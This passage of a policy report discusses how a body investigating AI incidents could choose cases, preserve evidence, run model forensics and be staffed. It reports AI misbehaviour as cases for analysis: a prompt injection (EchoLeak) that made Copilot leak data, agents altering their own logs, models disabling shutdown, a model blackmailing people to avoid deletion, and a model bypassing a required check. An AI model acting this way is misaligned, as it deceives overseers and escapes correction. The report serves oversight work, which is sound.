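Even a deep investigation achieves little if nobody acts on its findings, as in English maternity care. After the Washington collision, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that "we've seen this before". Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* describes aviation safety improvements that stalled for years because of cost and competing priorities.

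### What companies have reason to hide

The EU's AI Act requires providers to investigate their own serious incidents, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that it does not specifically require them to report what they find. The European Commission's reporting template does include the question "What went wrong with the system?" and one about the likely cause. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows.

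Companies in other industries have used this kind of freedom to protect themselves. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), a review of how nine US industries handle incident reports, cites research showing that carmakers under investigation by NHTSA denied defects and gave misleading answers to its questions. One later recalled its vehicles for the problem NHTSA had identified. Firms that expect a lawsuit may also deliberately keep fewer records, which hinders an investigator more than a misleading answer does.

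Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI may have needed that time to work out what had happened, so the delay doesn't prove that it was hiding anything.

Companies also have reasons to investigate thoroughly, if only because the same failure could hurt them again. Anthropic kept searching after its own hacking incidents and then published a less flattering explanation than its first one. The premise is true often enough that officials shouldn't rely on a company's account, but they don't have to repeat the whole inquiry. Someone with access to the logs could check the account in a few days and open a full investigation only if the logs didn't support it.

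Reporting requirements can also prevent harm without any investigation. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that required companies to report data breaches to attorneys general. The laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care when they knew they would have to report a breach.

Automatic investigations might make companies less willing to report incidents. If every serious incident is investigated, a manager has a reason to call a break-in at a supplier a configuration error. Some evidence supports this worry. In a survey of health care providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law protected their reports from discovery in court. Companies have also exploited gaps in definitions. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification,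 and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society argues that a well-designed reporting system would lower a company's legal risk. She told Bloomberg Government that a company that took part, learned from incidents and improved its systems could show a court that it had acted reasonably. That should reassure a company with a good record, but not one whose files show that it ignored warnings.

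Penalties for failing to report are a stronger answer, provided someone else can reveal the incident. The dead man's family has his phone, and 4,000 people know that their payments stopped. The supplier, however, may never notice that an agent copied its price list, so of the three incidents, the intrusion is the most likely to go unreported under a universal duty.

### Security, trade secrets and prosecutions

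An investigator's report on the intrusion could show others how to repeat it. Wei and Heim point out that sharing information about security weaknesses carries this risk, whereas sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning from them. The usual solution is to delay publication until the company has fixed the flaw. This works for a badly configured server, but less well for a flaw in the model's behaviour, which the developer may not be able to fix quickly and which other companies' models may also have.

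The objection is to publishing everything, so the body could still investigate and publish the cause and the recommendations while leaving out the exact instructions that triggered the agent's behavior. In the article that Common Dreams quotes, Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law protect certain confidential information. It matters who decides what to leave out. OpenAI had that power over METR's report, and a company in the same position will be tempted to treat embarrassing facts as trade secrets.

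Conflicts with prosecutors are harder to avoid. If the developer knew that the chatbot encouraged vulnerable users, prosecutors will want to interview the same engineers and read the same emails as the safety investigators. Engineers who fear being charged may refuse to talk to either group. Arnold and Llerena would give a single agency priority, which would spare the company duplicate inquiries but make the other agencies wait.

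In aviation, the FBI takes charge of an investigation when someone may have caused the accident deliberately. That test suits AI badly, because an agent can break into a server without any person having meant it to, and prosecutors may need months to decide whether anyone committed a crime. A body required to investigate every serious incident could not leave such a case to prosecutors, as a body that chooses its cases could. It could copy the logs at once, before anyone deletes them, and postpone its interviews and report, but a victim's family might then wait years for an answer.

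### Who decides which cases to drop

The Cyber Safety Review Board never examined SolarWinds, although the president had ordered it to, so it is reasonable to worry about letting investigators choose which incidents to examine. *Beyond Training* (2026) points to aviation, which separates airlines, regulators and accident investigators, and argues that without this separation operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad.

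MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that a coalition of AI policy and research leaders wrote to the administration after the Hugging Face breach to ask for an independent investigation. They would not have needed to ask if a universal duty to investigate had covered the breach.

A duty to investigate every serious incident still leaves officials a lot of discretion. They decide whether an event meets the definition, how many people to assign and when to stop. An official who wanted to protect a friendly company could assign its case to one junior investigator with a six-month deadline, which would attract much less attention than refusing to investigate. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has a broad legal duty to investigate accidents but has still not investigated some of them.

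An investigating body's protection from political pressure depends at least as much on who runs it and whether outsiders can see its decisions as on how many cases it must investigate. Even a body that investigated only one case in ten could address much of the concern about political pressure by publishing its criteria for choosing cases and a record of every decision.

### An explanation for the people harmed

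Of the premises for investigating every serious incident, the right to an explanation best withstands the objection about repeated incidents. If the man's death is the tenth of its kind, investigators may learn nothing new, but his family has as strong a claim to an answer as the first family did. Some parents in England's maternity programme valued their investigation for this reason.

Families don't automatically benefit from an investigation. In one of the studies that Lea and colleagues reviewed, hospital staff interviewed a child's parents only when they thought it would be useful, and they did so in 2 of 17 cases. A duty to investigate every serious incident would need to require investigators to talk to the people affected and show them the result.

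In the benefits case, by contrast, a safety investigation could explain why the system favoured some claimants over others, but a woman who lost $3,000 wants to know why her own payment stopped and when she will get it back. A caseworker with the power to correct the decision would help her sooner. A right to an explanation does not always include a right to a safety investigation, and if the two are treated as the same, she could wait two years for a report on the system.

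#### One incident or 4,000

The benefits case raises the same counting problem as the dosing software in nine towns, on a larger scale. The body could have to conduct 4,000 investigations or only one, depending on how it counts incidents. But a rule that groups cases too broadly would let a company combine unrelated failures into a single inquiry.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes even larger examples. At the peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual deepfakes an hour. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Nobody could investigate these cases one at a time, and a continuous harm has no moment when a duty to investigate would begin.

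Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harms as banks treat fraud. Companies would agree on categories of harm, measure the usual rate of each, and alert the authorities when a rate changed abnormally. This would catch a new version of a chatbot that suddenly did more damage, but not a benefits system that had been biased since its first day, because its error rate would never have changed.

### Rules for choosing cases

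Each alternative to a universal duty would treat the three incidents differently. In the table, the high threshold is California's definition of catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The random sample takes one case in 20.

| Rule | Chatbot death | Agent's intrusion | Biased benefits system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty above a high threshold | No investigation | No investigation | No investigation, even with all the losses added up to $12 million |
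| Every case, at a depth that depends on its importance | A short inquiry, or a longer one if it seems new | A short inquiry into how the agent got in | A full investigation if staff see the pattern, and thousands of short ones if they don't |
| Random sample of lesser cases | 95% chance of no investigation | 95% chance of no investigation | 95% chance of none if it counts as one incident, or about 200 separate cases if it counts as 4,000 |
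| Studies of similar incidents | Part of a study of chatbot deaths, perhaps with no separate account for the family | Nothing until similar intrusions accumulate | A good fit, once someone groups the decisions |
| Duty to publish reasons for not investigating | The family learns why nobody investigated, but not why he died | The public learns of the intrusion, but not its cause | Officials must defend leaving 4,000 people without an answer |

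#### Thresholds

A high threshold is cheap and predictable, but it would leave all three cases to the companies and the courts. Gomez and colleagues used ten real incidents to test more sensitive criteria, which are meant to identify incidents that need an international response. Five incidents were escalated, two led to a lower-level alert and three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The deepfakes and the psychological harm to chatbot users were escalated only because the testers had grouped many small harms together. Even then, the severity scale did not suit distress and loss of dignity well, because it was built for other kinds of harm.

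A legislature could use several lower thresholds instead. The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms include criteria for how many clients an incident affects, how long it lasts, how many countries it reaches and whether it costs more than €100,000. A €100,000 cost threshold would cover the benefits system but not the intrusion.

To cover the agent's intrusion into the supplier's server, the law would need a trigger that doesn't depend on harm. The World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox, and Gomez and colleagues would treat the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control the same way. The intrusion might well count as a loss of control.

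#### Tiered depth

Giving every case at least a short inquiry comes closest to a universal duty to investigate, and the NTSB has shown that this can work in aviation. However, the initial sorting of cases relies mostly on what the company has reported. An investigator could probably establish from the logs in a couple of days how the agent got into the server. Finding out why it tried would require running the model under different conditions, which $2,000 of damage would hardly justify. The body should therefore sort cases by what investigators might learn from them as well as by how much harm they did.

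#### Random sampling

If a body picks each lesser case with probability p, the chance that it picks at least one of n incidents with the same cause is:

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If investigators choose 5% of incidents at random, a failure that happens once has a 5% chance of being investigated. If it happens 20 times, the chance that they investigate at least one case is 64%, and at 60 times it is 95%. Sampling is therefore likely to miss rare failures even though it finds common ones, so it suits only the less serious cases.

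If incidents were chosen at random, nobody could lobby to influence the choice, and companies would have to keep proper records of every incident because any of them might be selected. The results would also show roughly how much the investigating body was missing. If a tenth of the sampled cases had an important new cause, about a tenth of the unsampled ones probably did too.

Random sampling could also supply the comparison group that the airline study lacked. Researchers could check whether organisations whose incidents the body investigated went on to have fewer incidents than those whose incidents it did not investigate. This would be difficult with a handful of AI developers, because they all read the same published reports. It might work with thousands of employers or public offices that use AI, provided the body delayed publishing its findings. But a bereaved family is unlikely to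 accept that chance ruled out an investigation of their case, so the body should exclude deaths from the sampling and handle them under another rule.

#### Studies of many incidents

*The Benefits of a Safety Studies Program* (2012) argues that studies of many events can find risks beyond the circumstances of any one accident, and GAO has praised the NTSB for doing such studies. A single study of the benefits system is plainly better than 4,000 separate investigations.

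It is hard to decide which incidents to group together. Gomez and colleagues would group incidents that share a root cause, but someone has to investigate at least a few of them to find that cause. Grouping by the kind of harm is easier, and it would have separated the pilot who didn't de-ice from the crew who forgot the engine covers. A body that relied entirely on studies would keep finding the patterns it already expected.

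#### Published reasons

A duty to publish reasons would take little work and could be added to any of the other rules, though it wouldn't by itself require any investigation. It would also expose some of the political pressure that worries supporters of a universal duty. Officials could use a stock phrase such as "insufficient prospect of new lessons", so the law should make them name the evidence they considered and let the people affected ask for a second decision.

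#### A combination

The rules work better together. A body could check the company's account of every serious incident and publish its reasons whenever it decided not to investigate further. It would have to open a full investigation when an agent escaped its operator's limits, or when someone died in a way investigators had not seen before. It would study repeated failures as a group and examine a random sample of the rest.

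The price-list intrusion would then get a full investigation even though it did little damage. The man's death would too, if it was the first of its kind. If it was the tenth, it would go into a study, and an investigator would still have to tell his family what the chatbot said to him. The benefits system would be the easiest to miss, because no rule for choosing cases can help until someone notices that 4,000 ordinary-looking decisions have something in common.

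## What a dedicated AI investigation body would need

An investigator needs records to check a company's account of an incident. A subpoena can't recover a log that the company has already deleted, so the first requirement is for developers to keep these records before any incident occurs.

### Records that have to exist already

The most detailed list of evidence comes from Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They look for causes in how developers built and trained the system, in the task, tools and information the agent had to work with, and in what the agent then did, such as overlooking an error message. Their evidence falls into three groups:

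| Records | What they include | What they help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The developer's standing instructions, the user's request, web pages and other outside text, the agent's written reasoning and actions, and the times | What the agent did, and whether an outside text diverted it |
| System documentation | The exact version of the model, how the developer trained it, the software around it, and a log of recent changes | Whether an update introduced the fault |
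| Tool records | Each tool's version, how the agent got access to it, what the agent tried to do with it, and any errors | Whether the fault lay in a tool or in how the agent used it |

Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Outside researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for a genuine request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the model's reasoning and the records of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix.

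Logs can contain personal information, so Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include only redacted versions. The developer would keep the full logs and give them to investigators on request.

It is harder to decide how long developers should keep the logs. In 2025 Anthropic stored its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers could arrange for Anthropic or OpenAI to store nothing. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police. If a customer's agent had sent it, the company might have erased the log before anyone knew about the tip. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that developers extend when an incident needs investigation, with longer storage for riskier uses such as agents that can spend a user's money.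 An extension helps only if someone notices the incident before the logs are erased, so the default period for risky uses should probably be at least a year.

GovAI wants the law to specify which data frontier developers must preserve. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, would also require companies to design systems that support investigation. They suggest an equivalent of the flight recorder, which might capture a snapshot of the model's technical data and surroundings during an incident. They expect companies to worry about trade secrets and security, and advise resolving these concerns early.

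Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent may be able to edit the logs that record what it did. Some of OpenAI's agents altered their own records during the Hugging Face breach. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. In practice, that would mean copying each log, as the agent works, to a system the agent can't reach.

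GovAI also asks for more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. A supplier that finds an agent has broken into its server may not know whose agent it was, and an investigating body has to identify the developer before it can demand logs.

### Access to the model

METR's July 2026 framework, which The Decoder describes, covers much more than the seven questions OpenAI allowed. Investigators would also determine which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the origin of the behaviour in training and judge whether the developer's planned fix would deal with it.

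Investigators can reconstruct much of an incident from complete transcripts, and they can interview staff about decisions that nobody wrote down. But to test an explanation, they have to run the models in similar situations. The UK's AI Security Institute could do this after its own incident, but METR and Redwood couldn't do it with OpenAI's main model. A preservation rule should therefore cover the model as well as its logs, even if the developer has withdrawn the model from use.

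To trace the behaviour to training, METR would have another AI model search the training records and count similar incidents. If agents had repeatedly broken out of their test environments during training and received high scores for it, investigators would have a strong lead. They could then retrain the model without those episodes (an ablation) and see whether the behaviour disappeared. This is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on the cause, but it is likely to be very expensive because it means repeating part of the training.

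*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) instead proposes giving a government agency extensive "black-box" access, which would let it send a model inputs and study the outputs, and some "white-box" access to the model's internal workings. In Ortega's hypothetical case, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. Investigators obtain the complete log of the criminal's requests and find a new trick for getting past the model's safety filter. They then vary the requests to learn which parts of the text made the trick work, and use the results to create a test for other developers. Ortega concedes that looking inside a model can't yet reliably explain why it produced a given output, and wants white-box access mainly to speed up the black-box tests.

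A body with this much access would attract attackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models from it and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A public body holding evidence from several developers would be a more attractive target than METR. It could reduce the risk by working on the models at the developers' premises and keeping only the logs it needs.

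### Telling a deliberate act from a mistake

Suppose a company discovers that its model has deleted the code that was monitoring it. If the model was only trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them may be enough. If it was evading oversight, it might get round the filter. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses a similar case to explain *model forensics*, the study of why a model took a harmful action. A harmful action counts as misalignment if the model knew it went against what the user wanted, and as a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm.

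The distinction also has legal consequences, because California's clause on deception depends on the model's purpose. A company may not know whether it has to report an incident until someone has investigated that purpose.

An alarming action is weak evidence of a bad motive. The post lists ten cases in which researchers looked more closely and found a more innocent explanation. In one, models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The models had received conflicting instructions, and they stopped once the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. In another, when people were about to delete Claude Opus 4.1, it blackmailed them in 86% of trials. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to think about what the situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals.

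Investigators usually start by reading the model's written reasoning for possible explanations. They then change one detail of the situation at a time and see whether the model's behaviour changes as each explanation predicts.

In one study, for example, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to add an automatic check to some software and save the result. The software already contained many errors, so the new check would block the save until the model fixed them. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing everything would be a lot of work.

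The researchers tested that explanation by reducing the number of errors, and the model took the shortcut less often. They also described the situation to the model as if it concerned someone else and asked what that person should do. If the model had misunderstood the task, some of its answers should have recommended leaving the errors alone, but none did. The researchers concluded that the model took the shortcut deliberately.

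They then looked for signs that the model was hiding what it had done by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. They reasoned that a model with something to hide would choose the narrow review more often after cheating, but this model didn't. They concluded that the model really was lazy but found no substantial evidence that it was misaligned, though they warn that they could easily be wrong, since the model may have misread the choice or recognised it as a test.

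The method also works only if the incident can be repeated, which requires at least the full transcript and a copy of the files as they stood at the time. Even then, an agent that used a live website may have received responses that nobody can reproduce. More capable models may misbehave only when an innocent explanation is available, and investigators would lose their best source of hypotheses if they couldn't read a model's reasoning. Anthropic has already had to revise an explanation that relied too heavily on what its models had written.

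An AI investigation body should expect some findings to remain uncertain. The NTSB's standard of "probable cause" would suit it well, provided each report also describes the tests investigators ran and the explanations they couldn't rule out.

### Powers and independence

Four sets of proposals describe who should investigate and with what authority. Besides the changes already mentioned, GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, a pilot of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and checks on whether developers carry out their repairs.

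Dixon and Frase, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, call for an independent agency alongside mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports and reports from the public. A follow-up from CSET sets out what a standard report should contain, and repeats the call for an agency because some facts won't be apparent when a company files its report.

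In Ortega's scheme, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system, arguing with evidence that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would be an incident, even if it did no harm, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it.

The smallest proposal is a guide for Utah from the Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training programme. Utah exempts some AI companies from certain rules while they test products under state supervision. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, Michelle Sipics, who wrote the guide, would have those companies pledge to publish investigation findings.

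| | Incidents covered | Who investigates | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use | Independent investigators | The developer plans repairs, someone checks them, and the industry shares the lessons |
| Dixon and Frase | "Significant" incidents, with the definition still to be written | An independent board | Recommendations for safety rules |
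| Ortega | Threats to national security from publicly released frontier systems | A government agency, which chooses its cases | Orders that all relevant developers must follow |
| Aspen guide | Harm from generative AI in Utah's supervised trials | Officials, developers and industry experts together | Published findings |

The proposals disagree on what counts as an incident. Ortega's proposal would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which happened during internal testing and mostly involved an unreleased model. Ortega says national security cases could in principle cover internal use too, and after the summer of 2026 there seems to be little reason to exclude it. GovAI's broader scope is better on this point.

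They also disagree about whether an investigator should give orders. Ortega points to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which investigates accidents and writes the rules. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the commission started a research programme that led to new fire safety rules in 1980. Binding orders avoid the problem of ignored recommendations. But an agency that issues orders may later have to investigate whether its own orders contributed to an accident, and company staff will be more guarded with an investigator who can change how their company operates. It would be safer to keep the roles apart and require a regulator to answer each recommendation by a deadline, as the Secretary of Transportation must answer the NTSB's.

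Sipics wants developers involved in the investigation, while Dixon and Frase want an independent board that also keeps companies accountable. The NTSB's party system already combines industry involvement with an independent board. Accountability is harder to reconcile with the legal protection GovAI proposes for candid reporters. The 2023 draft for the cyber board offers one answer, which was to protect what a company wrote for the board but not its existing emails and logs.

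The Utah pledge depends on what the state can offer in return. A company that wants relief from the rules has a reason to sign, but one that doesn't need relief can ignore the pledge. Sipics believes openness will spread as companies see others gain trust from it, but for the most serious incidents, a legal duty to publish would be much more reliable.

### The terms OpenAI gave its assessors

Recent arrangements between AI companies and outside assessors show what companies will agree to without a law. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public summary.

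After the breach, Anthropic pledged to have independent evaluators working inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on 12 September to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said they would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

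*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes each assessor's terms. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts), a narrower task than the survey it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

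This is still less access than an employee has. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, via Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. OpenAI responds that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

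OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Whatever the reasons for the firings, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

Some of the publication rules are reasonable. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not remove information merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

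Thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the first thing an investigator would ask about the restart in July. The law should let public investigators choose their own team, interview any employee without the employer present, and read relevant internal messages. The company could propose redactions, but someone else should decide whether to make them.

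A public body could still benefit from embedding staff at AI developers. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission placed at least two of its staff at every nuclear plant, as Ortega recounts. Inspectors based at a developer would already know its systems when something went wrong, and could secure the logs within hours. They might also become too friendly with the developer's staff, so the body should rotate them and keep them out of any investigation that examines their own oversight.

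### Finding the investigators

Money for this kind of work exists. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, roughly five times the CSB's annual budget. However, that money also has to fund model testing and reviews of companies' risk reports.

Qualified investigators may be hard to recruit. Someone investigating AI agents has to read code, design experiments on models and recognise when a result is an artefact of the test. AI companies want the same skills and can pay for them in shares. The NTSB spends an average of about $260,000 a year per employee on pay and benefits. That may not attract many researchers from a leading AI developer, and ordinary federal pay scales would leave little room to offer more. The statute should therefore let the body set its own pay for a limited number of specialists.

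Recruiting from existing assessors would create conflicts of interest, because several of them now work inside OpenAI. Goodfire's position is especially delicate. According to thezvi, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Former assessors should stay out of cases involving recent clients or systems they helped test.

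Not everyone on the staff would have to be an AI researcher. Many questions about an incident concern who approved a test, which alarm went unanswered and why nobody read a warning, and an experienced accident investigator could learn enough about AI to ask them. At MNSI, trained investigators similarly run the cases, and clinical advisers supply the specialist knowledge.

### Letting AI read the evidence

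AI can make up for some of the shortage because it reads far faster than people. But analysis agents made mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation, so people still have to check what AI writes.

Checking that output takes more work than one might expect. Suppose AI agents summarise 1,300 transcripts, and people read a random 60 in full without finding a serious error. If 5% of all the summaries were wrong, a sample of 60 would still miss every error about one time in 20:

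> 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

So the investigators could not confidently rule out an error rate just under 5%, or about 60 bad summaries. At 50 hours per million tokens, reading even 60 transcripts of a million tokens each would take one person 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of work.

Checking what a summary includes is much quicker than checking what it leaves out. If an AI reader has to cite a passage for every claim, a person can look up each passage in minutes. To test for omissions, investigators could plant invented events in copies of some transcripts and count how many the AI reader finds. They could also give the same transcripts to models from two different developers and have people read the passages where the results differ. Both models may miss the same things, so people should still read the transcripts closest to the central events themselves.

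### An illustrative staffing plan

The figures below are assumptions for a hypothetical national body that receives 200 qualifying incident reports a year. The body checks the company's account of every incident and investigates some further.

| Work in a year | Cases | Person-days per case | Total person-days | Computing per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the company's account | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | $5,000 |
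| Ordinary investigation | 24 | 100 | 2,400 | $100,000 |
| Full investigation | 4 | 500 | 2,000 | $1 million |
| Study of repeated failures | 2 | 300 | 600 | $300,000 |

The estimate of 500 person-days for a full investigation is about how long Apollo's team will work at OpenAI if all six members do nothing else for four months. The computing costs are guesses. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of computing for an inquiry that took roughly 60 person-days, but most incidents will involve far fewer agents than the Hugging Face breach did.

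The total is 6,000 person-days, enough to fully occupy 30 investigators with 200 days each for casework. Adding a fifth for spare capacity, so that one large incident doesn't delay other investigations, brings the number to 36. Half are technical specialists, whose assumed cost is high because the body has to compete with AI companies for them.

| Yearly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| 18 technical specialists at $500,000 each, including benefits | $9 million |
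| 18 other investigators at $250,000 each | $4.5 million |
| 14 support staff, such as lawyers, security engineers and people who keep families informed, at $250,000 each | $3.5 million |
| Computing | $8 million |
| Board members, premises, security and travel | $5 million |
| Total | $30 million |

This is about twice the CSB's budget and a fifth of the NTSB's. With 50 staff, the body would be about as large as the CSB at its largest.

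Doubling one assumption at a time, while keeping support staff and premises the same, changes the total as follows:

| Assumption doubled | New total |
|---|---|
| Incidents, with the same share going on to each kind of deeper work | $51.5 million |
| Person-days for every case | $43.5 million |
| Cost of each technical specialist | $39 million |
| Computing for every case | $38 million |

The number of incidents, which nobody knows, affects the total most because more incidents require more staff time and computing. If the body received 1,000 reports a year and took the same share on to deeper investigations and studies, it would need 180 investigators and about $116 million. If it checked all 1,000 but kept the number of deeper investigations and studies at 30, it would need 60 investigators and about $43 million. The rule for opening a deeper investigation therefore affects the total almost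 as much as the legal definition of an incident.

The plan leaves out retraining. A single $30 million retraining experiment would double the year's budget, so the body could afford one only if the developer had to pay for it or the experiment used a much smaller model. But a developer would probably go to court before spending $30 million to find its own fault, and a small model may not reproduce the behaviour of a large one.
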